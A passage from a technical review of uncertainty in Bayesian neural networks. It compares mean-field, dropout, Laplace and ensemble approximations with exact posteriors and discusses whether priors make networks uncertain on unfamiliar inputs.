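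Repulsive ensembles change the training so that the networks approach the posterior by design. Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin introduced them in 2021, and Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the update for network $i$ as

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\big[\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\nabla\log\rho(w_i)\big],$$

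where $\rho$ is the density of the ensemble's own networks. The first term pulls each network towards high posterior probability, as in ordinary training. The second pushes it away from places where the other networks crowd together. The forces balance when $\log\rho$ and the log posterior have the same slope everywhere, and two densities that satisfy this condition are equal. In the limit of infinitely many networks, the ensemble therefore matches the posterior.

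In practice, one estimates $\rho$ from a handful of networks by placing a smooth bump on each and adding the bumps. With ten points in a space of millions of dimensions, this estimate is very crude. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to distance between functions, since reordering a network's units can change its weights a lot without changing the function it computes. Function-space versions therefore apply the repulsion to the networks' outputs. The choice of inputs at which to compare these outputs matters a lot, because repulsion on the training inputs may not produce disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

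A simpler compromise is to train an ordinary ensemble and estimate the posterior's spread around each member, either by fitting a Laplace approximation or, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend, by starting a sampler there. Both methods capture uncertainty near the peaks as well as differences between them, but neither guarantees that each peak receives the right share of the posterior probability.

Farquhar doubts that the label "Bayesian" is worth much. The classical arguments that rational agents must follow Bayes' rule apply only to exact inference, so they justify neither mean-field variational inference nor ensembles. Farquhar proposes judging each approximation by how well it serves particular decisions. This is sound advice for an engineer choosing a method. The label still matters for interpreting experiments, because an ensemble's success at flagging unfamiliar inputs is evidence for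 the Bayesian posterior only to the extent that the ensemble and the posterior agree.

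## Proofs and small problems that compare the approximations with the exact posterior

In linear regression with Gaussian noise, a few lines of algebra give the exact posterior. Networks with one or two inputs and a few dozen hidden units are small enough to sample thoroughly with HMC. If the hidden layers are instead made infinitely wide and the prior is scaled to match, the network becomes a Gaussian process, whose exact predictions need only matrix algebra. In all these cases, researchers can compare an approximation's uncertainty with the correct one.

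*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an approximation can fail. The chosen family of distributions may contain no member whose predictions resemble the posterior's, in which case better training will not help. Or the family may contain a good approximation that training does not select.

### Mean-field inference in linear regression

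Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that in linear regression the mean-field Gaussian overestimates the predictive variance, on average, for inputs like the training data. It does so even though its distribution over the weights is too narrow when the posterior correlates them.

Suppose the model is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ plus noise, where the noise and the prior on each weight all have a variance of 1. There are ten training inputs, five at $(1,1)$ and five at $(-1,-1)$, so they all lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. If $X$ is the matrix with one input per row, the exact posterior has the inverse covariance

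$$\Sigma^{-1} = X^\top X + I = \begin{pmatrix}10&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

The epistemic variance of the prediction at an input $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$. $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies the unit vector along the data, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, by 21, so the exact variance there is 1/21. It leaves the unit vector across the data, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, unchanged, so the variance there is 1. This is the same as under the prior, because the data contain no information about the difference between the two weights.

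The best mean-field Gaussian has the correct mean and gives each weight a variance of 1/11, which is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Because the weights are independent and equally uncertain, the approximation's variance is also 1/11 at every input of length 1, whatever its direction.

| Unit input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
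| Along the data | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1.91 |
| Across the data | 1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.09 |

Mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty about the familiar input by almost a factor of two and gives the novel input only an eleventh of the correct variance. The bigger problem for an operator who wants a warning is that both inputs get the same variance, so the novel one does not stand out.

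The two ratios in the table average to exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues show that this always happens when one averages over the principal directions of the posterior, so understatement in some directions requires overstatement in others. Their main theorem concerns the average variance over the training inputs. With $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same prior variance $s^2$ for every weight, the mean-field average exceeds the exact one by

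$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s^2}\,\big(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma-\mathrm{Tr}\,S\big),$$

where $S$ is the mean-field covariance and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of the weights. Mean-field inference never overstates this total, so the difference cannot be negative. The narrower the approximation is in total weight variance, the more it overstates the uncertainty of predictions on familiar inputs. In the example the excess is $(22/21-2/11)/10\approx0.087$.

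The error grows when the same information is spread over more weights. Suppose $P$ inputs always equal one another, and the input vectors keep the same length as $P$ increases. The exact variance along the data remains 1/21, but the mean-field variance becomes $1/(1+20/P)$. With 1,024 weights it is 0.98, close to the prior variance of 1, even for input vectors that the model has seen repeatedly. If the entries keep their size instead and the vectors get longer, the mean-field variance stays at 1/11 while the exact variance along the data falls to $1/(1+10P)$. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in regression on real datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, and they offer it as one reason cold posteriors can improve predictions.

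### The gap between two clusters

If a factory has measured a machine only at low and high speeds, a model fitted to these data should be less certain about the speeds in between. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot properly express this added uncertainty if its approximate posterior is a mean-field Gaussian or comes from Monte Carlo dropout.

When dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two points it is at most the larger of the variances at those points. The mean-field result is slightly weaker. If the line segment between two points passes through the origin, the variance at any position closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. The same bound holds on lines that cross a plane $x_d=0$ at right angles. Engineers usually centre their data on the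 origin, so these lines often run through the middle of the training set.

The proof begins with the output, $\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $\psi$ is the ReLU and $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$. For fixed weights in the first layer, independence of the output weights gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each squared term is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so the sum of these terms cannot be low at two points and high between them. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, which would let the variance be low at both clusters and higher between them. In dropout the first layer is fixed, so the formula gives the whole variance. A mean-field Gaussian has a looser bound because it also makes the first layer random, which adds a second source of variance.

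Changing the prior, the dropout rate or the optimiser does not help, because the theorems apply to every distribution in the two families. The exact posterior has no such restriction. Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in a plane. HMC and the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with far more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. The mean-field and dropout networks showed no more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters. In this problem, the overconfidence therefore came from the approximation rather than the model or prior.

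### Whether more layers help

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian over its weights can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely. Their construction uses two units in the second hidden layer and gives nearly all the weights variances close to zero. One unit computes the desired mean, apart from a constant. The other computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the variance of the network's output is the square of that unit's value, which equals the desired variance.

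A similar theorem holds for dropout, but only if dropout never removes inputs. If it does, even very deep networks cannot have low variance at two points whose mean predictions differ greatly.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, extended the theorem from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution. They also looked for evidence that depth makes the posterior itself more suitable for mean-field inference. They trained networks of about 1,000 weights to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used HMC to sample around a single peak of the posterior. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly mattered in deeper ones. The experiment measured distances between distributions over weights, so it did not test predictions in a gap.

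Foong and colleagues tested whether variational inference finds the good approximations. At 300 points along a line through the two clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the exact infinitely wide network by that of the approximation. Mean-field and dropout networks were often about ten times too confident in the gap and somewhat too uncertain at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from networks that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, optimising the ELBO removed it. The optimiser could not have been the only problem, since the objective led away from a good solution.

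In reply, Farquhar trained mean-field networks with 100 units per layer on 1,500 points from two stretches of a noisy sine wave. In the gap between the stretches, the three-layer network's predictions were clearly more uncertain than the single-layer network's, though less uncertain than HMC's. This shows that training can find some of the missing uncertainty. But Farquhar chose the temperature, which sets the balance between prior and data, from values between 0.1 and 100, so the result is not evidence about the ordinary ELBO.

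### Very wide networks

Adding units to each layer can make mean-field inference worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied regression networks with an odd activation function, meaning that $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, such as the hyperbolic tangent. They proved that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian approach those of the prior as the network gets wider. The exact posterior still fits the data as the width grows.

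With one hidden layer of $M$ units and no final bias, the output is $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i w_i\,\phi(a_i(x))$, and every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The first part of the argument is that the best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed its gain in fit, which has an upper bound that does not rise with the width. Because the divergence includes half the sum of the squared weight means, this bound also limits how far training can move the means in total, however many weights there are.

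Second, independence implies that the average output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i\mathbb E[w_i]\,\mathbb E[\phi(a_i)]$. Because $\phi$ is odd, $\mathbb E[\phi(a_i)]$ is zero unless the means of the incoming weights or bias have moved away from zero. Both factors in each product thus depend on the same limited amount of movement, and the result is

$$\big|\mathbb E[f(x)]\big|\le\frac{2}{\sqrt M}\Big(1+\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt D}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

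where $D$ is the number of inputs. The right side goes to zero as $M$ grows. The exact posterior avoids this because it can correlate the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit. The average of $w_i\,\phi(a_i)$ can then differ from zero even if all the weight means are zero.

The effect appeared at ordinary widths in a problem with only two training points, labelled −1 and +1. Networks with more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero, the prior's average. This is consistent with the theorems about depth, because good mean-field approximations exist in wide networks with several layers but do not maximise the ELBO.

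It is less clear how much this matters for large networks. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and $n$ examples, the proof requires a width much greater than $n^{L+1}$. With three hidden layers and 1,000 examples, that is well over a trillion units per layer. Coker and colleagues accept that their bounds are too loose for networks of normal size. The theorem also fails for the ReLU, which is not an odd function. They constructed a dataset that a ReLU network about four million units wide could fit, while a network with an odd activation reverted to the prior. On their other datasets, though, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they became wider, whether or not their predictions approached the prior. Engineers often scale down the divergence term in the ELBO, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may work by relaxing the limit on the weight means.

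### Dropout and the amount of data

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread of Monte Carlo dropout depends on the dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. According to Foong and colleagues, Osband and two co-authors developed this objection in a 2018 paper, arguing that if the dropout rate and weight decay are fixed, duplicating the training set leaves the predictions unchanged, and in a linear model the uncertainty does not fall as the dataset grows.

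A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose $y=w$ plus noise, the noise and prior variances are both 1, and the $n$ labels average 1. The exact posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$. If the weight is trained with dropout, with a keep probability of 0.9 and negligible weight decay, its trained value is 1. The model then predicts 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.09. This happens to nearly match the exact variance for ten examples, but it is about 900 times too large for 10,000. If the labels average 10, the dropout variance rises to 9, but the exact variance does not change.

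Defenders of dropout reply that neither setting should stay fixed. Foong and colleagues note that the variational derivation requires the weight decay constant to decrease with more data to keep the prior the same. Decreasing it makes no difference in the example, where the variance comes entirely from the dropout rate. The more important reply is that the rate can be tuned, either on held-out data or by learning it along with the weights, as in concrete dropout, a 2017 method by Yarin Gal, Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall. Dropping a useful weight adds to the error on every example, so the best rate falls as the dataset grows.

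The spread then responds to the amount of data, but it may still be wrong. Applying the concrete dropout objective to the single-weight model with ten examples gives a dropout rate of about 1% and a variance of about 0.009, a tenth of the exact value. In a real network many units share one rate, so the error could be quite different. Tuning the rate also cannot produce the missing uncertainty between clusters in a network with one hidden layer, because the variance is convex at any dropout rate.

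### Laplace approximations far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as one scales up its input. Hein and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this, because the highest score's lead keeps growing. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence below 1, even if only the last layer is uncertain.

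The proof uses the linearised network and approximates the class probability by the sigmoid of $m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the score. Far from the data, multiplying the input by $\delta$ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by about $\delta$, so their ratio approaches a constant. If $m=4\delta$ and $v=16\delta^2$, the confidence is 0.81 at $\delta=1$ and never rises above 0.83, whereas the ordinary network's confidence approaches 1. But if $v$ is only $\delta^2$, the limit is 0.998. The theorem therefore prevents the confidence from approaching 1 but doesn't ensure that it is low enough to be useful.

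The theorem holds for any Gaussian over the weights that has some variance in every direction, whether or not it approximates a posterior. The result therefore supports adding variance to the weights and is not specific to Bayes' rule. In the Laplace approximation, a wider prior lowers confidence on ordinary inputs as well as far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the prior width to give good predictions on held-out data and low confidence on images of random noise.

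They then tested the network on noise with its pixel values multiplied by 100. For a classifier of two easily confused CIFAR-10 categories, the last-layer Laplace approximation reduced the average confidence on this noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, but it also reduced the average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The test was fairly easy because the noise was a magnified version of the images used for tuning.

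The theorem does not cover ten classes, and the results there were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, a handwritten-digit network still had 99.9% confidence with a last-layer approximation, but 55.6% with a Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers. The approximations helped little with more realistic images. In distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the last-layer approximation raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964, and the Kronecker-factored one lowered it to 0.948.

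In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) aim to bring the confidence down to equal probabilities. They attribute the remaining overconfidence to the variance growing only with the square of the distance. They add an independent random function to each output of the trained network. This function is a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks lie farther and farther out. Its mean is zero, so it doesn't change the network's average output. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. If $v$ in the example becomes $16\delta^2+\delta^3$, the confidence is 0.64 at $\delta=100$ and 0.52 at $\delta=10{,}000$.

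This repair changes the prior without making the approximation more accurate. A finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any line away from the origin, so its variance under the exact posterior also grows only with the square of the distance. The added variance depends on how far an input is from the centre of the data, but an unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the same range as a familiar one and may be no farther away. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest also applying the idea to the network's internal features, which helps only if those features place unfamiliar images far from familiar ones.

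### From small problems to large networks

A single counterexample shows that a method does not always reproduce the posterior's uncertainty, but not how often it fails in large networks. Farquhar doubts that the theorems about gaps matter for tasks such as image recognition. They cover only regression with one hidden layer, and only certain lines through the input space. Bounding the variance throughout a region requires adding up the variances at all the corners of a box around it. With ten inputs the box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners without violating the bound, and for an image with thousands of pixels the bound is too loose to be useful.

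The problem can still appear with many inputs, however, because real data may vary mainly in a few directions. Foong and colleagues examined 11,934 records from ship propulsion systems, which have 14 inputs but vary mostly along one direction. They used active learning, in which the model selects the examples to be labelled. Each model started with five random records and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the record it was most uncertain about. The table gives the error on held-out records. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

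| Model | Error after choosing by uncertainty | Error after choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact infinitely wide network, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The mean-field network with one hidden layer never chose a record from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, as expected from the theorem. With four layers, its choices were no longer harmful but were no better than random. Farquhar warns that active learning is a poor test of posterior quality because selecting the data introduces its own biases. That concern also applies to the exact model, yet choosing records by its uncertainty cut the error by two thirds.

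The regression result of Odgers and colleagues may extend to large networks for a similar reason. Mean-field inference overstates uncertainty most when there are many weights and the data constrain only a few directions in weight space. Trained neural networks fit this description, since their loss is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few. As a first check, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to fit two networks, with layers of 16 and 512 units, to a one-dimensional sine wave. Both fitted well on average, but the wider one was much less certain where it had data. They had no exact posterior for either network, so they could not tell how much of that uncertainty was excessive.

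At full scale, Farquhar and colleagues could only compare approximations with one another. They collected results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy. The effect on calibration was less consistent. For two networks fitted with the same method, leaving out the correlations roughly doubled the calibration error, from 0.020 to 0.046 and from 0.028 to 0.057. Between two different methods, the one without correlations had the lower error, 0.029 against 0.080. Correlations evidently matter less for accuracy than many researchers had assumed, but all these results are on familiar images, and every method compared could be far from the exact posterior.

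The choice of prior also makes it harder to extend these results to large networks. Foong and colleagues point out that the common choice of a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. They used smaller weight variances so that the exact posterior would be a sensible standard of comparison. Their results may therefore not carry over to networks that use a standard Gaussian prior.

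## What an exact posterior says about unfamiliar inputs when the model class is right

Better inference cannot help if the exact posterior is itself confident about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that this can happen even when the model class contains the true function. In their simplest example, the class has only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the labels come from $g$.

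Suppose that $h(x)=g(x)+1$, that the noise has variance 1, and that the prior gives each function a probability of one half. Each training example adds an average of 0.5 to the log odds in favour of $g$. After 20 examples the odds are typically about $e^{10}$, or 22,000 to 1, and the epistemic variance has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.00005. This variance is the same at every input, so even if all 20 training inputs lay between 0 and 1, it is as low at $x=1{,}000$ as at $x=0.5$.

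### From two functions to neural networks

Neural networks can represent vastly more functions, so the example alone says little about deep learning. The general argument runs as follows:

1. An out-of-distribution input is one that is improbable or impossible under $p(x)$, the distribution of the training inputs.
2. The likelihood scores labels for given inputs. It contains no model of $p(x)$, so nothing in Bayes' rule directly raises the uncertainty where $p(x)$ is low.
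3. Disagreement can still flag such inputs, provided that the functions that fit the data agree near the data and differ elsewhere.
4. Whether they differ elsewhere depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the architecture and the prior over weights together.
5. Under common architectures and weight priors, the disagreement does not follow $p(x)$.

Only the last step is an empirical claim, and most of the paper's experiments concern it.

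To rule out approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning study infinitely wide networks. Each hidden unit adds a random term to the network's output. If the weights are independent under the prior, with a mean of zero and a variance divided by the width of the layer, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as the width grows. Neal showed this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two groups extended it to deep networks in 2018. The prior over functions is then a Gaussian process, and its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. With training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance at a new input $x$ is

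$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k_x^\top\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf k_x = k(x,x)-\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i).$$

$K$ and $\mathbf k_x$ correspond to $K_{DD}$ and $k_{Dx}$ in the formula for the linearised Laplace approximation. The kernel in that formula depends on the trained network, but here it comes from the prior alone. Multiplying out the matrices gives the coefficients $\beta_i(x)$.

The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, does flag unfamiliar inputs. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training input reduces the variance only within a few length-scales $l$. The sum in the posterior variance formula resembles a kernel density estimate, which approximates the input density $p(x)$ by placing a smooth bump on every training input. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus $p(x)$.

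For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x^\top x'/d$ for inputs with $d$ components, and $\cos\theta=k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)k_0(x',x')}$. The constants $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the prior variances of the weights and biases. This kernel breaks the analogy with density estimation in two ways. The prior variance grows with the squared length of the input, and the covariance between two outputs depends on lengths and angles, so it need not fall as the inputs move apart.

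The effect appears in a small calculation with one label at each of the inputs $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, and with the noise variance, the length-scale and both prior variances set to 1.

| Input | Distance to nearest training input | RBF variance | ReLU variance before data | ReLU variance after data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a training input | 0 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.76 |
| (0, 0), between the two | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
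| (4, 4), beyond one of them | 2.8 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 2.74 |
| (2, −2), off to the side | 4.0 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 2.01 |

Under the ReLU prior, the midpoint between the two training inputs has a lower variance than the inputs themselves, even though it has no data. The point $(4,4)$ is as far from the data as the midpoint but has five times its variance. More labels raise the midpoint's variance above that of the training inputs. With ten labels at each input, the ReLU variance is 0.10 at the inputs and 0.38 at the midpoint, which fits the finding of Foong and colleagues that an exact ReLU posterior can be more uncertain in a gap. The contrast is much weaker than under the RBF kernel, where the variance at the midpoint is eleven times that at the inputs.

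A different activation function can fix this. D'Angelo and Henning point out that networks with a cosine activation have a kernel close to an RBF kernel away from the origin. Networks built from radial basis functions also have a kernel close to RBF, but their uncertainty shrinks at large distances. Their units respond only near their centres, and a Gaussian prior places few centres far out, so the outputs for distant inputs hardly vary.

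### Finite networks and images

D'Angelo and Henning next used HMC to sample finite networks, with 20 training points from two clusters in a plane. The uncertainty maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks, and uncertainty in the ReLU networks again matched the location of the data poorly. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or between the rings.

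The sampling was fairly limited. Each proposal took 50 leapfrog steps, with a step size of 0.0001 for networks of 100 units, so it changed a typical weight by about 0.005. Even 5,000 such moves in random directions would shift a weight by only about 0.35. The agreement with the exact infinite-width results is more reassuring than the length of the runs, but it was judged by comparing plots by eye.

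The ReLU does better on images. D'Angelo and Henning again used exact Gaussian processes, each trained on 1,000 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. They tested whether the variance could separate new images of those two digits from images of the other eight digits or of clothing. For the infinitely wide ReLU network, the AUROC averaged 0.884 for digits and 0.995 for clothing. For an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 5, it was 0.892 and 0.979. The RBF kernel thus had almost no advantage, despite its better theoretical credentials. In a space of 784 pixels, some unfamiliar images are closer to a training digit than some ordinary test digits are, so no single length-scale works for all of them.

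An exact posterior can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well, but nothing guarantees that it will. The ReLU network may have succeeded with clothing partly because pictures of clothing contain more bright pixels than digits do, and the prior variance grows with the length of the input vector. Since nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input, D'Angelo and Henning also suggest generating inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. When they searched flat slices through the space of images, the images with the lowest uncertainty under the ReLU network barely looked like digits.

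### Generalising and being uncertain

Some disagreement far from the data disappears because the prior contains useful knowledge. D'Angelo and Henning compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one, which allows only repeating functions, on 35 noisy points from about two periods of a sine wave. The periodic kernel cut the average squared error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, although the errors varied considerably between runs. It also raised $\log p(D)$, a common criterion for choosing a prior, from −27.6 to −23.5. But its uncertainty repeats too, so an input a thousand periods away has exactly the same variance as the matching input in the training range.

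They conclude that good generalisation may conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. One constructed dataset cannot show how often this happens, but the mechanism is general, because any assumption about how the labels continue beyond the data reduces the variety of functions there. Whether that is a loss depends on what the uncertainty is for. If the wave is periodic, the predictions a thousand periods away are accurate, and the operator loses only a signal that the input is new.

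### From a prior on weights to a prior on functions

Few engineers choose a weight prior by considering which functions it favours. Drawing weights from the prior and plotting what the network computes shows these functions. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) did this in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, for networks with a hyperbolic tangent activation and a standard Gaussian prior. As they increased the depth from two layers to eight, the functions tended towards horizontal lines. Under such a prior, a few labels determine the line's height at every input, much as they settle the choice between $g$ and $h$.

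They found a different problem in LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Averaged over 200 draws from the prior, the ten digits were about equally probable. But each draw assigned nearly all images to one class, which few people would defend as a prior belief about handwritten digits.

The training data may not reveal a bad choice of prior. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning compared two Gaussian priors, one with its variance divided by the layer width and one without this scaling. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

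Tran and colleagues propose choosing the functions first. They take a Gaussian process with a suitable smoothness and scale as the target, and then adjust the parameters $\psi$ of the weight prior, such as one variance per layer, until the network's random functions resemble draws from the target. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is small if one can turn one distribution into the other by moving little probability over short distances:

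$$\min_\psi\ \max_{\phi}\ \Big(\mathbb E_{f\sim \mathrm{GP}}\,[\phi(f_{\mathcal M})]-\mathbb E_{f\sim \mathrm{NN}(\psi)}\,[\phi(f_{\mathcal M})]\Big).$$

The vector $f_{\mathcal M}$ contains a function's values at a set of measurement points. A second neural network, with limited steepness, serves as $\phi$ and learns to distinguish the two kinds of function. The procedure alternates between improving $\phi$ and adjusting $\psi$. It requires only random draws from both distributions, and the resulting weight prior works with any ordinary sampler.

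Tran and colleagues used stochastic gradient HMC for their main experiments. The table gives their results for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. A hierarchical prior treats the variance of each layer's weights as unknown and gives it a distribution.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian prior | 85.3% | 0.498 |
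| Gaussian prior matched to the target | 86.9% | 0.429 |
| Hierarchical prior, not matched | 87.3% | 0.409 |
| Hierarchical prior matched to the target | 88.2% | 0.381 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 87.8% | 0.393 |

The matched hierarchical prior also beat the ensemble on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the test images, at every level of severity. These clear improvements make the prior a plausible cause of the cold-posterior effect. However, about two thirds of the accuracy gain over the standard prior came from making the variances flexible, without any reference to functions.

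The choice of measurement points limits what the method can do for unfamiliar inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues drew these points from the training images, so nothing forced the prior to match the target on other kinds of image. D'Angelo and Henning describe this as a general difficulty with function priors. An engineer must specify where the desired behaviour should hold, and specifying it for unfamiliar inputs in advance is much like training on examples of them.

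Later methods have not removed this dependence, which is hard to avoid when the method uses a KL divergence. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that the divergence between a parametric approximate posterior and a typical Gaussian-process prior over functions is infinite. This is because the functions that a network with finitely many weights can produce have total probability zero under the prior. A common workaround is to compare the posterior and prior only at selected points.

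One such method, FSP-Laplace, adds a Gaussian-process prior to the linearised Laplace approximation. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses a version that adds a penalty based on this prior during training, at a chosen set of context points. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library that includes FSP-Laplace, recommends the method for scientific problems, where researchers often know something about the answer, such as that it is periodic. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) made the activation functions adjustable as well, and found that even one wide hidden layer can then match a complicated target.

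### The architecture as part of the prior

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, think critics make too much of vague weight priors. They argue that a prior on weights has meaning only together with an architecture, and that architectures already encode a great deal about the problems people use them for. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters across an image, so it treats an object similarly wherever it appears.

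Their evidence comes largely from networks with random weights. Such a network can remove noise from a photograph without training on any other image. Passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%, and penalising large weights added only two more percentage points. Wilson and Izmailov also drew LeNet-5 networks from Gaussian priors of several widths and measured the correlation between the outputs for pairs of digit images. The correlation was always higher for images of the same digit than for images of different digits, although the networks had seen no labels.

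They also respond to the objection that some draws from the prior put every image in one class. A large prior variance produces large scores, which push the softmax outputs towards 0 or 1. A smaller variance avoids this, and even with a large one, conditioning on some data corrects the scale. However, they checked this correction on CIFAR-10 test images, which come from the same source as the training images, so the check doesn't show that the posterior is sensible about an image of a house number.

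The same limitation applies to most of the defence. Correlated outputs for similar images help a network generalise, because a label for one image of a 7 then carries information about other 7s. In the variance formula, the same correlations reduce the uncertainty about any image that is similar to the training data under the prior, even if it shows something new. Wilson and Izmailov expect uncertainty to grow away from the data, because more functions remain consistent with the data there, and their HMC runs on a one-dimensional problem show this between clusters. This expectation is reasonable for a flexible prior, but the periodic kernel shows that it does not always hold.

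### More data and less uncertainty

Five years later, Wilson co-wrote a much more sceptical paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that as ordinary training data accumulate, the posterior concentrates, and in the limit the networks drawn from it stop disagreeing. Epistemic uncertainty then disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist, so it cannot be a measure of novelty.

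They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a larger network trained on ImageNet. As they added training examples, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at flagging unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of the MAP estimate.

The conclusion is too broad for Bayesian models in general, because the posterior need not concentrate everywhere. In a last-layer model it usually does. Once the training features span all directions, the variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for every image. But if a ReLU unit in an earlier layer is inactive on every input that the training source can produce, data from that source do not constrain its outgoing weight, which keeps its prior distribution. The same is true of weights attached to a pixel that is always black. Models drawn from the posterior can therefore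 disagree on any input that activates the unit. D'Angelo and Henning likewise accept that variance may persist outside the range of the training inputs even with infinite data, and question whether it should still be called epistemic. Young's coin-flip example, in which one bit of mutual information remains however much data is collected, has the same structure.

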